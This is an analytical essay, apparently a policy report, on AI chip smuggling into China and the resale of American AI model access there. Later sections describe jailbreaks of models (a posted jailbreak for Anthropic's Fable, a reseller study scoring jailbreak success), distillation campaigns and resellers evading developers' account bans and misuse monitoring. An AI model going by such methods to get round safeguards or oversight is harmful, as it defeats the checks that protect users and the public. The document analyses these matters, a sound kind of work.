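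The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) defended themselves in a joint statement, writing that Commerce investigators had inspected the company, Megaspeed, in June 2025 and that the Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. They added that the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six smuggling cases. The new export rule came out the same day, and The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) described the Commerce Department as scrambling to show that it was cracking down. If the insiders are right, the number of prosecutions is a poor guide to the amount of smuggling, because dropping a case lowers the detection rate without stopping any chips.

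### Counting diverted chips

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, by counting chips that left the lawful supply chain (diversion) and chips that reached users in China (resale). Every smuggled chip has to go through both steps, so the two counts should roughly agree.

The diversion count includes 12 cases from indictments and news reports in 2024 and 2025. These cases involved about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The second figure is higher because a newer chip can do the work of more than one H100. Two of the cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power.

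The larger case, with about 141,000 H100-equivalents, involves Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors announced the arrest of its cofounder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw. They accuse him of routing $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty, and the prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself. They give a firm figure only for April and May 2025, when they say $510 million worth of servers reached China. They also allege that the sham company could not have stored or used most of what it bought, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in servers went to China.

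Megaspeed accounts for another 111,000 H100-equivalents. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The 111,000 figure is based entirely on this difference of 50,000 chips. Because the missing chips may not be in China, Epoch AI treats the number diverted as anywhere from zero to 50,000.

A stricter count that included only the $510 million worth of Supermicro servers and left out Megaspeed would cut the alleged total from 282,000 to about 59,000 H100-equivalents.

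The researchers discounted the alleged cases because some accusations may be false or exaggerated, using a middle value of 80% for the accuracy of the reporting. They then divided by the detection rate, using a middle value of 25%, to account for undiscovered smuggling. They reason that finding one repeat offender also exposes that person's earlier shipments, so investigators should discover more smuggling than they intercept. The main text gives a range of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%.

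The next table shows how much this choice matters. The middle column takes every allegation at face value. The right-hand column starts from about 150,000 H100-equivalents, the total left after taking the midpoints of the Supermicro and Megaspeed ranges and applying the 80% discount to everything.

| Assumed detection rate | Total smuggled if all 282,000 are real | Total smuggled if 150,000 are real |
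|---|---|---|
| 80% | 353,000 | 188,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 250,000 |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 600,000 |
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |

The top and bottom rows use the same evidence but differ by a factor of eight. The right-hand column nearly reproduces the diversion count's published result, a median of 530,000 with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. So most of the uncertainty comes from a rate that nobody has measured for chips.

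Using a single detection rate also assumes that the undiscovered schemes resemble the discovered ones. A rate of 25% means three hidden chips for every known one. That would be equivalent to three more schemes the size of Supermicro's and three more the size of Megaspeed's escaping notice, which seems like a lot. A company that buys billions of dollars' worth of servers attracts attention, so investigators have probably found a larger share of the big schemes than of the small ones. But cases take a long time to become public. The bureau stopped Supermicro's shipments to the alleged sham company long before the indictment, and similar cases from 2025 may still be secret.

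### Counting sellers

The resale count multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers, each moving between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and took both ranges from Grunewald and Fist. Using values near the middle of these ranges, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips. The lowest values give about 8,000 and the highest 1.8 million. Epoch AI then raised the result because some buyers arrange their own smuggling without using a visible seller. For 2024 and 2025 together, the resale count has a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

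Sales per seller are the weakest part of this calculation. News reports collected by Grunewald and Fist suggested an average of about 200 chips a year. At that rate, 75 sellers would move 15,000 chips, about a ninth of the 140,000 they estimate for 2024. Most of the rest depends on assuming that some sellers sell far more than the average. That assumption is reasonable, because reporters found single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, but nobody knows how many such sellers there are.

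The online listings provide a rough check. Listings that gave the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips each for servers and 400 each for single cards. If the other listings had similar stock, all 132 would total roughly 100,000 chips. However, some listings were probably fake, and the biggest sellers have little reason to advertise.

Epoch AI blended its two counts, giving more weight to diversion, to get its published median of 660,000. The blended interval, 290,000 to 1.6 million, is narrower than the interval for either count because averaging two estimates partly cancels their errors, provided the errors are unrelated. However, five of the 12 diversion cases, all small, also appear among the resale evidence. The Financial Times' report of $1 billion worth of chips sold in China during the H20 ban may also describe some of the same servers as the Supermicro indictment. The true uncertainty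 is therefore probably wider than the blended interval.

### Three estimates from one model

CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk have published the other main estimates. ChinaTalk's analyst Aqib Zakaria projected the CNAS figure for 2024 into 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's comparison, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist (CNAS) | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
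| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |

The estimates of the number of chips are fairly close, but the estimates of computing power differ more because Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in newer models. It assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100.

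The agreement among these three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS model, Epoch AI's resale count has much of the same structure, and all three rely on the same few newspaper investigations. If the reporters happened to meet unusually large sellers, all three estimates are too high.

The CNAS model has also accounted poorly for large schemes. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist gave even odds that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024, and they later raised their estimate for that year to about 140,000. In the newer model, they gave only a 20% chance that smugglers were also using cloud companies as fronts to buy tens of thousands of chips at a time. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases resemble that method much more than the smuggling by small sellers that made up most of the model.

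The three estimates cover only smuggled chips. They exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers, and renting them was generally lawful until November 2026. China's total access to American computing power is therefore larger than these estimates.

### Nvidia's denial

AI chips have been smuggled into China, though Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, used to say there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Quartz reported in July 2025 that he thought the servers, at nearly two tons, were too heavy to smuggle unnoticed. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, had told lawmakers, "It's happening. It's a fact." The two-ton figure applies to Nvidia's largest systems, but most of the reported smuggling involved single cards and servers that hold eight chips.

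Nvidia had also acted on its own suspicions, putting Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after Commerce investigators asked for records of sales to the company. By 2026 its spokespeople no longer denied the smuggling. Nvidia told Gerut that diversion was "a recipe for failure" because it does not service smuggled systems, and that its own checks had led to prosecutions. Huang stepped down after reports of an affair with Megaspeed's chief executive, among others, according to CyberScoop.

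The company had a commercial reason to play down the problem even without that connection. Proof of widespread smuggling could lead the bureau to restrict sales to Southeast Asia, as it eventually did.

Huang's case against the controls did not depend on his denial. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Nvidia would benefit from lifting the controls, but people who don't sell chips make similar arguments.

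### Have the controls sped up Chinese chips?

Critics say the controls pushed China to make its own chips. Kumar (2025) argues in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* that better chips only make AI cheaper and that China can save money in other ways, such as cleverer software and cheap electricity. The controls also made chips a matter of national pride and drew a wave of investment into Chinese chipmakers.

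Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) adds that Beijing no longer trusts American suppliers because Washington keeps changing the rules on what they may sell. It compares this to bank cards, where China kept Visa and Mastercard out of its domestic market for years, at some cost to its own shops, while the local network UnionPay improved.

McGuire replies with his December 2025 estimate that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as those of Huawei, China's leading designer, and that the gap would grow to 17 times by late 2027. Even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, it would produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia. Some of Huawei's apparent progress came from evading the restrictions, since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made almost three million silicon dies for Huawei's AI chips.

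Kumar describes how hard China is trying to make its own AI chips, while McGuire describes how many it has managed to make. Both can be right because Washington also restricts the machines that Huawei's suppliers need to make advanced chips. The chip controls send Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia, and the machinery controls limit how many of them it can supply. So the chip controls probably sped up China's own industry and cost Nvidia sales that it may never win back, but Huawei was still a long way from replacing those sales. On McGuire's figures, at least, Huawei's chips failed the foreign availability test in American export law on both quantity and quality.

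### Prices and shortages

Defenders of the controls also cite the smuggling itself as evidence that the controls work. They argue that nobody would pay a smuggler's price, which can reach 1.5 to 2 times the normal one, if the same chip were easy to buy legally. In two deals where Epoch AI's tables give both prices, the buyers paid about 1.3 and 2.1 times what the manufacturer charged. By contrast, Chinese resellers sell access to American AI models at a discount.

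The evidence from 2024 is mixed. Grunewald and Fist, who support the controls, found that smuggled chips did not cost much more than chips bought lawfully in the United States and usually arrived within weeks. They also cite a Financial Times report that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Neither finding suggests a severe shortage.

By late 2026, a server with eight H200s was selling in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000), about three times its price a year earlier. A server with newer Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. Both figures come from one anonymous source in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

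A tripled price does not prove that the American controls had started to restrict supply. The price had tripled since the previous year, but it was not necessarily triple the price in other countries, because demand for AI chips was growing everywhere. More importantly, Washington was allowing H200 sales by then and Beijing was holding them up, so the price of the H200 in Shenzhen reflects China's restriction at least as much as America's. The Blackwell price is better evidence because the United States still banned those chips, but it needs to be compared with what buyers elsewhere were paying that month.

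Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's, so China had about 9% of the world total, including smuggled chips. At the top of Epoch AI's range, 1.6 million, it would have had 12% or 13%. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China, according to McGuire. Revenue is a different measure from computing power, and China's share would probably have fallen anyway because American companies have since spent so much on data centers. Still, China appears to have far fewer chips than it would have bought without the controls, whichever detection rate is right.

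Chinese companies also say that the controls hold them back. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money. Brookings, which opposes the controls, accepts that a shortage of computing power has kept Chinese models months behind American ones. It is therefore hard to argue that the controls are futile, although they could still do America more harm than good.

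### The H200: allowed by Washington, discouraged by Beijing

According to the regulation argument, users will leave the gray market if they can buy lawfully. The US ban on the H20 chip, from April to July 2025, gives this some support. Smuggling surged during the ban, and demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when it ended. Epoch AI could not tell whether that demand recovered after Beijing rejected the H20.

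The H200 should have been a better test because it is much more powerful. In January 2026 the United States began considering license applications for it case by case and imposed a 25% tariff on the chips passing through America on their way to China. In late February a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but by mid-May they had received no chips. Trump said the Chinese "chose not to" buy because they wanted to develop their own.

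Beijing then relented a little. In July, The Information reported that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s to train AI models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but wanted them to run the trained models on Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that the two companies later received chips, although most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

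By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Small quantities had also entered the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, AsiaOne reported, so some Chinese buyers were now using the gray market to get around their own government's restrictions.

On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending October 25. She said, without giving a reason, that Nvidia was no longer shipping them and had no plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

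The $2.4 billion in sales is hard to reconcile with a stockpile of 600,000 chips. At $25,000 each, the price that Epoch AI's case table implies for an H100, that sum would buy about 96,000 chips. The two anonymous sources who gave the 600,000 figure may be wrong. If they are right, Nvidia must have sold most of the stockpile in another quarter or not yet booked the sales.

Either way, the claim by Brookings in June that American companies had "exactly zero" of China's AI chip market is out of date after these sales. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, for over $35 billion. Beijing is clearly willing to buy American chips when it needs them, though it is trying to depend on them less.

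The H200 episode is therefore a poor test of the regulation argument, because the chips never became easy to buy legally. Washington allowed sales, but Beijing mostly did not. Some buyers turned to smugglers, and nobody can say how much smuggling would have remained if both governments had allowed the sales.

### Harm that nobody can count yet

The chip controls are mainly supposed to prevent future harm, since China might use the chips for better weapons, surveillance or AI models. Researchers who counted vaping injuries and gambling losses were measuring harm that had already happened. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, warned in 2025 that China was already using AI built on smuggled American components to modernize its military and develop nuclear weapons, but nobody has published a list of incidents that smuggled chips caused.

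Some evidence does show who buys the chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, mostly hidden inside larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defense industry. Trade data also showed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, going through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

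C4ADS counted 56 chips, far fewer than the 280,000 that Epoch AI estimates for 2025. It included only chips named in the documents, and it says its findings almost certainly understate the total. The findings are useful because they identify buyers whom the controls were meant to stop. But a university with defense contracts also does ordinary research, and a purchase record does not show how the chip was used.

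Ukraine's anti-corruption agency counted 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons and traced 72% of them to the United States, according to Gerut. Ukrainians could do this because they had the wreckage. Grunewald and Fist point out that chips in a Chinese data center leave nothing comparable for outsiders to examine. The lack of known incidents is therefore weak evidence that smuggled chips are harmless, and people who argue that the chips are dangerous have to rely on a forecast.

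Part of the forecast can be checked, because the controls are also meant to slow the development of China's AI models, and outsiders can test those models and sometimes learn which chips they were trained on. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by early 2025 whose training hardware was known, only two were trained on Chinese chips. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which critics cited as proof that the controls had failed, were trained on H800s, which were legal to buy until October 2023. Those chips were almost as good as the best American ones, so the models' performance is weak evidence of how well Chinese developers would do without advanced American chips.

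## American AI models resold in China

A Chinese company that cannot buy enough American chips can still use American AI models, because the models run on chips abroad. Anthropic and OpenAI do not sell access in China, so customers there go through resellers, such as those in Haidian, who relay their requests.

### Cheap, open and hard to measure

Resellers usually charge 1 yuan, about 15 cents, for an amount of Claude use that Anthropic sells for a dollar. Qian, whose May 2026 study most later accounts repeat, puts their prices 70% to 90% below official prices. The trade is so open that programmers keep public lists ranking the best-known resellers by current price and reliability. Some companies buy the resold model and build it into their own products, so some people in China may be using Claude without knowing it.

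The official price is a high benchmark for measuring the resellers' discount. Anthropic charges by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word, but it also sells flat monthly subscriptions, which cost heavy users far less per token. This difference accounts for part of the discount. Another part comes from resellers who pay with stolen cards and so have almost no costs to recover, but Qian could not determine how large that part is.

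Buyers may also use more tokens than they would buying directly from Anthropic. Developers normally charge very little for text the model has already processed, but buyers can lose that saving when a reseller relays their requests. Some resellers may also inflate bills on purpose. A 90% discount disappears if the reseller bills ten times as many tokens for the same job, and a 70% discount disappears at just over three times as many. Nobody has published a measurement of how much resellers inflate bills.

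News reports in October 2026 described a fast-growing market. 안 (2026) wrote in *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, a ZDNet Korea column, that the trade had grown throughout the year and that The Information put the number of resellers at thousands to tens of thousands. A count of resellers is hard to interpret because some buy access wholesale from others, so the same access can pass through several shops. Growth is plausible, since Chinese programmers like Claude and the models have improved, but nobody has published customer or sales figures for any two years that would show the rate.

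### Who puts up with it

Anthropic tightened its restrictions with an ownership rule in September 2025 and identity checks in April 2026, but Qian reported in May that resellers were still selling Claude at up to 90% off. In *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, Chang (2026) writes that Anthropic stepped up its detection in July after reports that Ant Group and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, had found ways around the restrictions.

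Beijing did very little for most of this time. Qian writes that the trade becomes riskier as a business grows, which gives successful resellers a reason to stay small. This may help explain why the trade consists of so many tiny sellers. Their small size also makes the trade harder to measure.

### Distillation

The harm American officials discuss most is distillation, which means training one AI model on another's answers. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude, and the company objects when they do.

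Anthropic can count the requests that reach its servers and has published figures several times in 2026. The February figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The June figure comes from a letter to American senators, reported in Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026), and Lawfare gives its dates. The September figures are in 안's column. An exchange is one request and the model's reply.

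| Announced | Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot AI | Not given | over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | over 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| September | Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
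| September | DeepSeek | Two weeks in July | 12.1 million |

The three February figures add up to the often-repeated total of 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies, accounted for less than 1% of those exchanges.

The number of exchanges is probably the firmest part of the accusation, since identifying who sent them takes more inference. Anthropic matched internet addresses and technical details of the requests, and in some cases other companies had noticed the same actors. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. This sounds convincing, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic published totals and descriptions, not the underlying records.

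The number of accounts is a poor measure of distillation. The 24,000 accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer with an AI coding tool could produce in days. Anthropic therefore relied on patterns, such as tens of thousands of nearly identical prompts aimed at one skill. It also found a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. If those accounts are among the 24,000, most of the "fraudulent accounts" belonged to a business that also served ordinary programmers. Qian similarly thinks that Anthropic and the White House mistook a large general market for a tool that a few Chinese labs had designed for themselves.

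Anthropic's two counts for Alibaba also show how uncertain the trend is. The June figure works out to about 640,000 exchanges a day. Even if all 28.8 million of those exchanges fell within the period of the September count, at least 122 million more must have followed in June and July, or about 2.2 million a day. Either Anthropic had missed much of the earlier traffic, or Alibaba more than tripled its pace around the time Anthropic complained to the Senate, in which case the accusation did not deter it.

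The American government has made the same accusation with fewer numbers. In an April 23 memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" that used tens of thousands of accounts, according to Lawfare. He conceded that the copied models do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The memo commits the administration to sharing information with American developers. A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of the companies responsible and authorize sanctions on them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

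According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US government's cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies on September 8 and said they had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. "Billions" is a loose figure. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges alone would be about 150 billion tokens. Two days later Anthropic named seven companies, five of which were also on the agencies' list. This overlap is only limited confirmation, because Anthropic shares its technical evidence with the authorities.

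None of these figures shows how much the Chinese models gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how important distillation is to China's AI industry. This matters for Anthropic's most ambitious claim, that people are wrong to take the rapid progress of Chinese labs as proof that the chip controls have failed, because that progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic adds that distilling on this scale takes advanced chips.

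The argument is coherent, and if it is right, a DeepSeek model is weaker evidence of what China can do alone than critics of the controls suppose. But supporting it requires an estimate of how much worse the Chinese models would be without Claude's answers, and Anthropic has not published one. The 150,000 exchanges it attributed to DeepSeek in February seem too few to account for a "significant part" of its models' abilities, although a few well-chosen examples can teach a model a lot.

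Critics in the United States and China have mostly attacked Anthropic's motives. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) sets the accusation beside the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case over its own training data. Others think Anthropic wants Washington to restrict its rivals, according to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng, who says distillation is common across the industry and Anthropic is trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that Anthropic added to its list 11 weeks later. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the charge as an excuse for new technology controls.

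Nobody outside Anthropic has checked its count or the names attached to it. This is a better objection than calling the company hypocritical and self-interested, which may well be true but doesn't affect whether the count is right.

### Beijing finds a reason to object

In September, Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of a new practice: secretly passing their own customers' questions to Claude. A person using Moonshot's chatbot, Kimi, might think Kimi had answered when Claude had. Real questions are better training material than invented ones and harder to tell apart from normal use.

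Some of the user data forwarded to Claude was sensitive. According to 안, Anthropic said that a user it suspected of links to the Chinese military had uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked Kimi whether a person was behaving oddly. Kimi forwarded the footage to Claude. DeepSeek also forwarded data from engineers building a case-management system for a local police force.

China first responded officially the day after the American agencies' advisory, defending distillation as a technique that everyone uses, including American companies. Two weeks later, according to 안, The Information reported that China's internet regulator had questioned all seven companies on Anthropic's list and then concentrated on Moonshot and DeepSeek. Officials had visited both companies but had not decided on a punishment.

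안 suggests that the regulator cared which way the data moved. Distillation brought American capabilities into China, while forwarding customers' questions sent Chinese police and military data to an American company. If he is right, Beijing stopped tolerating the practice once it bore some of the harm. But the regulator was investigating the two AI companies, and there is no sign that it acted against the resellers in Haidian.

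### What the buyers get

There is better evidence about one harm to buyers of resold access, which is getting a worse model than they paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, looked for resellers in the code that researchers publish with their papers. Of 92 projects from two 2024 conferences that used commercial AI models, 21 had used a reseller. By tracing the resellers' addresses in the code, the team found 17 resellers and 187 papers that had used them, 116 of which had passed peer review.

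The team then put the same questions to three popular resellers and to the official services. On a test based on the American medical licensing exam, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of the questions correctly through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

Qian and 안 both wrote that Zhang and colleagues had audited 17 resellers, but they tested only three and explicitly decline to generalize to the other 14. Qian and *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* also cite the 37% as evidence that resellers secretly swap in cheaper models, but the study's results don't support that reading for this model.

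The researchers identified the models with a fingerprinting test, which sends a fixed set of prompts and compares the replies with those of known models. The test matched the model at all three resellers to Gemini-2.5-flash. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause of the failures. Since all three resellers failed to almost the same degree, perhaps they ran the real model with settings that cut its reasoning short, or bought access from the same faulty supplier.

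The fingerprints give better evidence of swapping elsewhere. Of the 24 combinations of reseller and model, 11 failed the fingerprint test. At two resellers, the model sold as OpenAI's GPT-5 looked like GLM-4, a much smaller Chinese open model. When tried on services whose models were known, the test wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones, a rate that would produce fewer than one false failure among 24 combinations. But in four of the 11 failures, the fingerprint pointed to a larger or newer model from the same company, which a reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to choose. The results suggest that two of the three resellers frequently supplied something other than what they advertised, and that some of this was probably fraud.

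The study tested models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, but not Claude, the product that Chinese programmers most want from resellers. Nobody has done a comparable audit of Claude.

Resold access may be worth buying even when its quality is bad. If a buyer pays 10% of the official price and the model gets 37% of its answers right instead of 84%, each right answer costs about 23% of what it would at the official price. If the buyer pays 30%, each right answer costs about 68%. This works for a programmer who can run the code to check it, but not for a patient who can't tell which medical answers are wrong.

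The harm also reaches people who never bought anything from a reseller. Zhang and colleagues tried to trick Gemini-2.5-flash into breaking its rules and scored its answers, with higher scores meaning more harmful answers. With the most effective trick, the model scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. A safety researcher who had used a reseller would have reported that Google's model was safer than it is, and readers of that researcher's paper would have had no way of knowing.

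Resellers may also profit from their buyers' data, since records of programmers at work would be good training material for another AI company. Some Chinese developers told Qian that this is where the resellers really make their money, but the claim that resellers systematically sell these logs is unverified, as Qian said in May. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* later stated that claim as fact, though it cautioned elsewhere that some of her claims lacked independent confirmation.

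In September Anthropic alleged that a data vendor had sold SenseTime stored conversations between resellers' customers and Claude. 안 treats this as the missing proof. He discloses that he helps MiniMax, another accused company, in the Korean market, so he has no obvious reason to favor Anthropic. But Anthropic competes with SenseTime, and this is one allegation about one buyer. It makes the general claim more likely but does not show how common the practice is.

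### Not knowing who is asking

A developer that sells directly to customers can link a request to an account, a payment and sometimes an identity document, and can cut the customer off. Resale breaks that link. If Anthropic bans a reseller's account, the reseller can usually replace it within hours, Qian writes, and the customer may hardly notice.

Resale also weakens the tools that developers use to find organized misuse. Anthropic's Clio system, which looks for patterns across many conversations, once exposed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines. Such patterns are harder to see when one person's requests are mixed with other people's.

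The loss of oversight is certain because it follows from how resale works, but there is almost no data on the resulting harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, hacking and attempted biological misuse, but it can only include misuse that Anthropic noticed. Nobody has estimated how much more misuse came through resellers, although British security officials have reported that some hackers use resold access.

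Anthropic's success in tracing Chinese labs is consistent with its complaint about lost oversight if large campaigns are easy to notice and single users are not. A lab sends millions of similar requests over several months and its engineers leave traces, while someone who wants help with one dangerous project may send a few hundred. The camera footage from Chengdu is an intermediate case. Its sender had no account with Anthropic and presumably did not know that Claude was involved, but the company could guess at a military connection from the footage itself.

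### The June order

The Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, was much stricter than the company's own ban. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the order required a license for foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and so covered some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had released the two models that Tuesday. Fable, which had extra safeguards, was available to the public, while Mythos was only for trusted partners, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026).

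Anthropic received the order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, without details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Two days before the order, a well-known figure had posted a jailbreak for Fable on X, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026). The government relented within weeks, and foreign users regained access to Fable by about July 1.

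Anthropic answered the government's danger argument with a version of the harmlessness argument. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said that the jailbreak had turned up only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. Outsiders could test this claim about marginal risk by giving the same code to GPT-5.5.

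Anthropic's other evidence was mixed. It had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours with outside experts, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. That gives its case some support. The absence of any known harmful result gives much less, because the model had been public for only three days. Anthropic had also warned that Fable "could be misused to cause serious damage" without its safeguards, so officials had some reason to worry when one failed, even narrowly.

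However, barring foreigners was an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because Americans could use it too and a foreigner who went through a reseller might look like an American. The order had its effect only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from Americans and so shut everyone out.

Rivals quickly promoted their own models. The next day, Knowledge Atlas, the company behind z.ai, released GLM-5.2 under a license that lets anyone download and use it. A day after that, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as offering frontier performance without the risk of export controls.

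Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, take these launches as proof that Washington cannot keep AI to itself and that trying drives customers to Chinese models. They say the timing was no coincidence. This is probably true of the advertising, but models take a long time to train, so the companies must have had them nearly ready. The launches show that competitors saw an opening, but not how many customers switched. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite the rise of Chinese open models from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers a choice of models, to about 61% among its top models. That rise is measured from late 2024, so much of it probably came before June.

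They also overstate the damage to American labs. They say the order would lock out most of the labs' engineers, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born. But many foreign-born engineers are American citizens, whom the order did not cover.

They don't examine whether GLM-5.2 could do what officials feared Fable would do, and whether the order was futile depends on that. If it could, withholding Fable protected nobody. If it couldn't, the order kept a capability from foreign users for almost three weeks, but also from Americans. Export law's foreign availability test considers quality for this reason, and a launch announcement isn't enough to establish it.

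Graylin and Rosenwasser have a stronger point about trust. A foreign company that builds its business on Fable now knows that it could lose the model on a Friday evening, and lifting the order doesn't change that. The damage is hard to measure, as were the foreign sales that American software companies said they lost over encryption in the 1990s.

The shutdown also worked against the gray market in a way that Anthropic's ban never has. With Fable off everywhere, resellers had no Fable to resell, though they could still have sold another model under its name. A government that wanted to stop people from sharing PGP had no way to shut it off like this. But a developer that shuts off a model everywhere also cuts off its lawful customers.

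### How much the ban achieves

The argument that Anthropic's ban is futile looks strong for ordinary Chinese programmers. Access is cheap and easy to find, and it survived a series of new restrictions, so defenders of the ban have to point to drawbacks other than price.

The best reply from the ban's supporters is that resold access is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues found that 15 of the 17 resellers they studied were individuals who did not properly identify themselves, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the paper was finished. A student can accept that risk, but a bank would be reckless to send customer records through an anonymous seller who might close next month. So the ban may keep Claude out of large, cautious organizations even if it does little to stop individuals, which would resemble the 40-bit rule's effect on corporate encryption. However, the reports about Ant Group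 and ByteDance count against this, since both are large companies that apparently got access without relying on a small reseller.

Anthropic's ability to trace people matters only if those people face consequences. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. Alibaba's count kept rising through the summer. The sanctions in the House bill would add some consequences, but a programmer who loses an account mostly just has to find another one.

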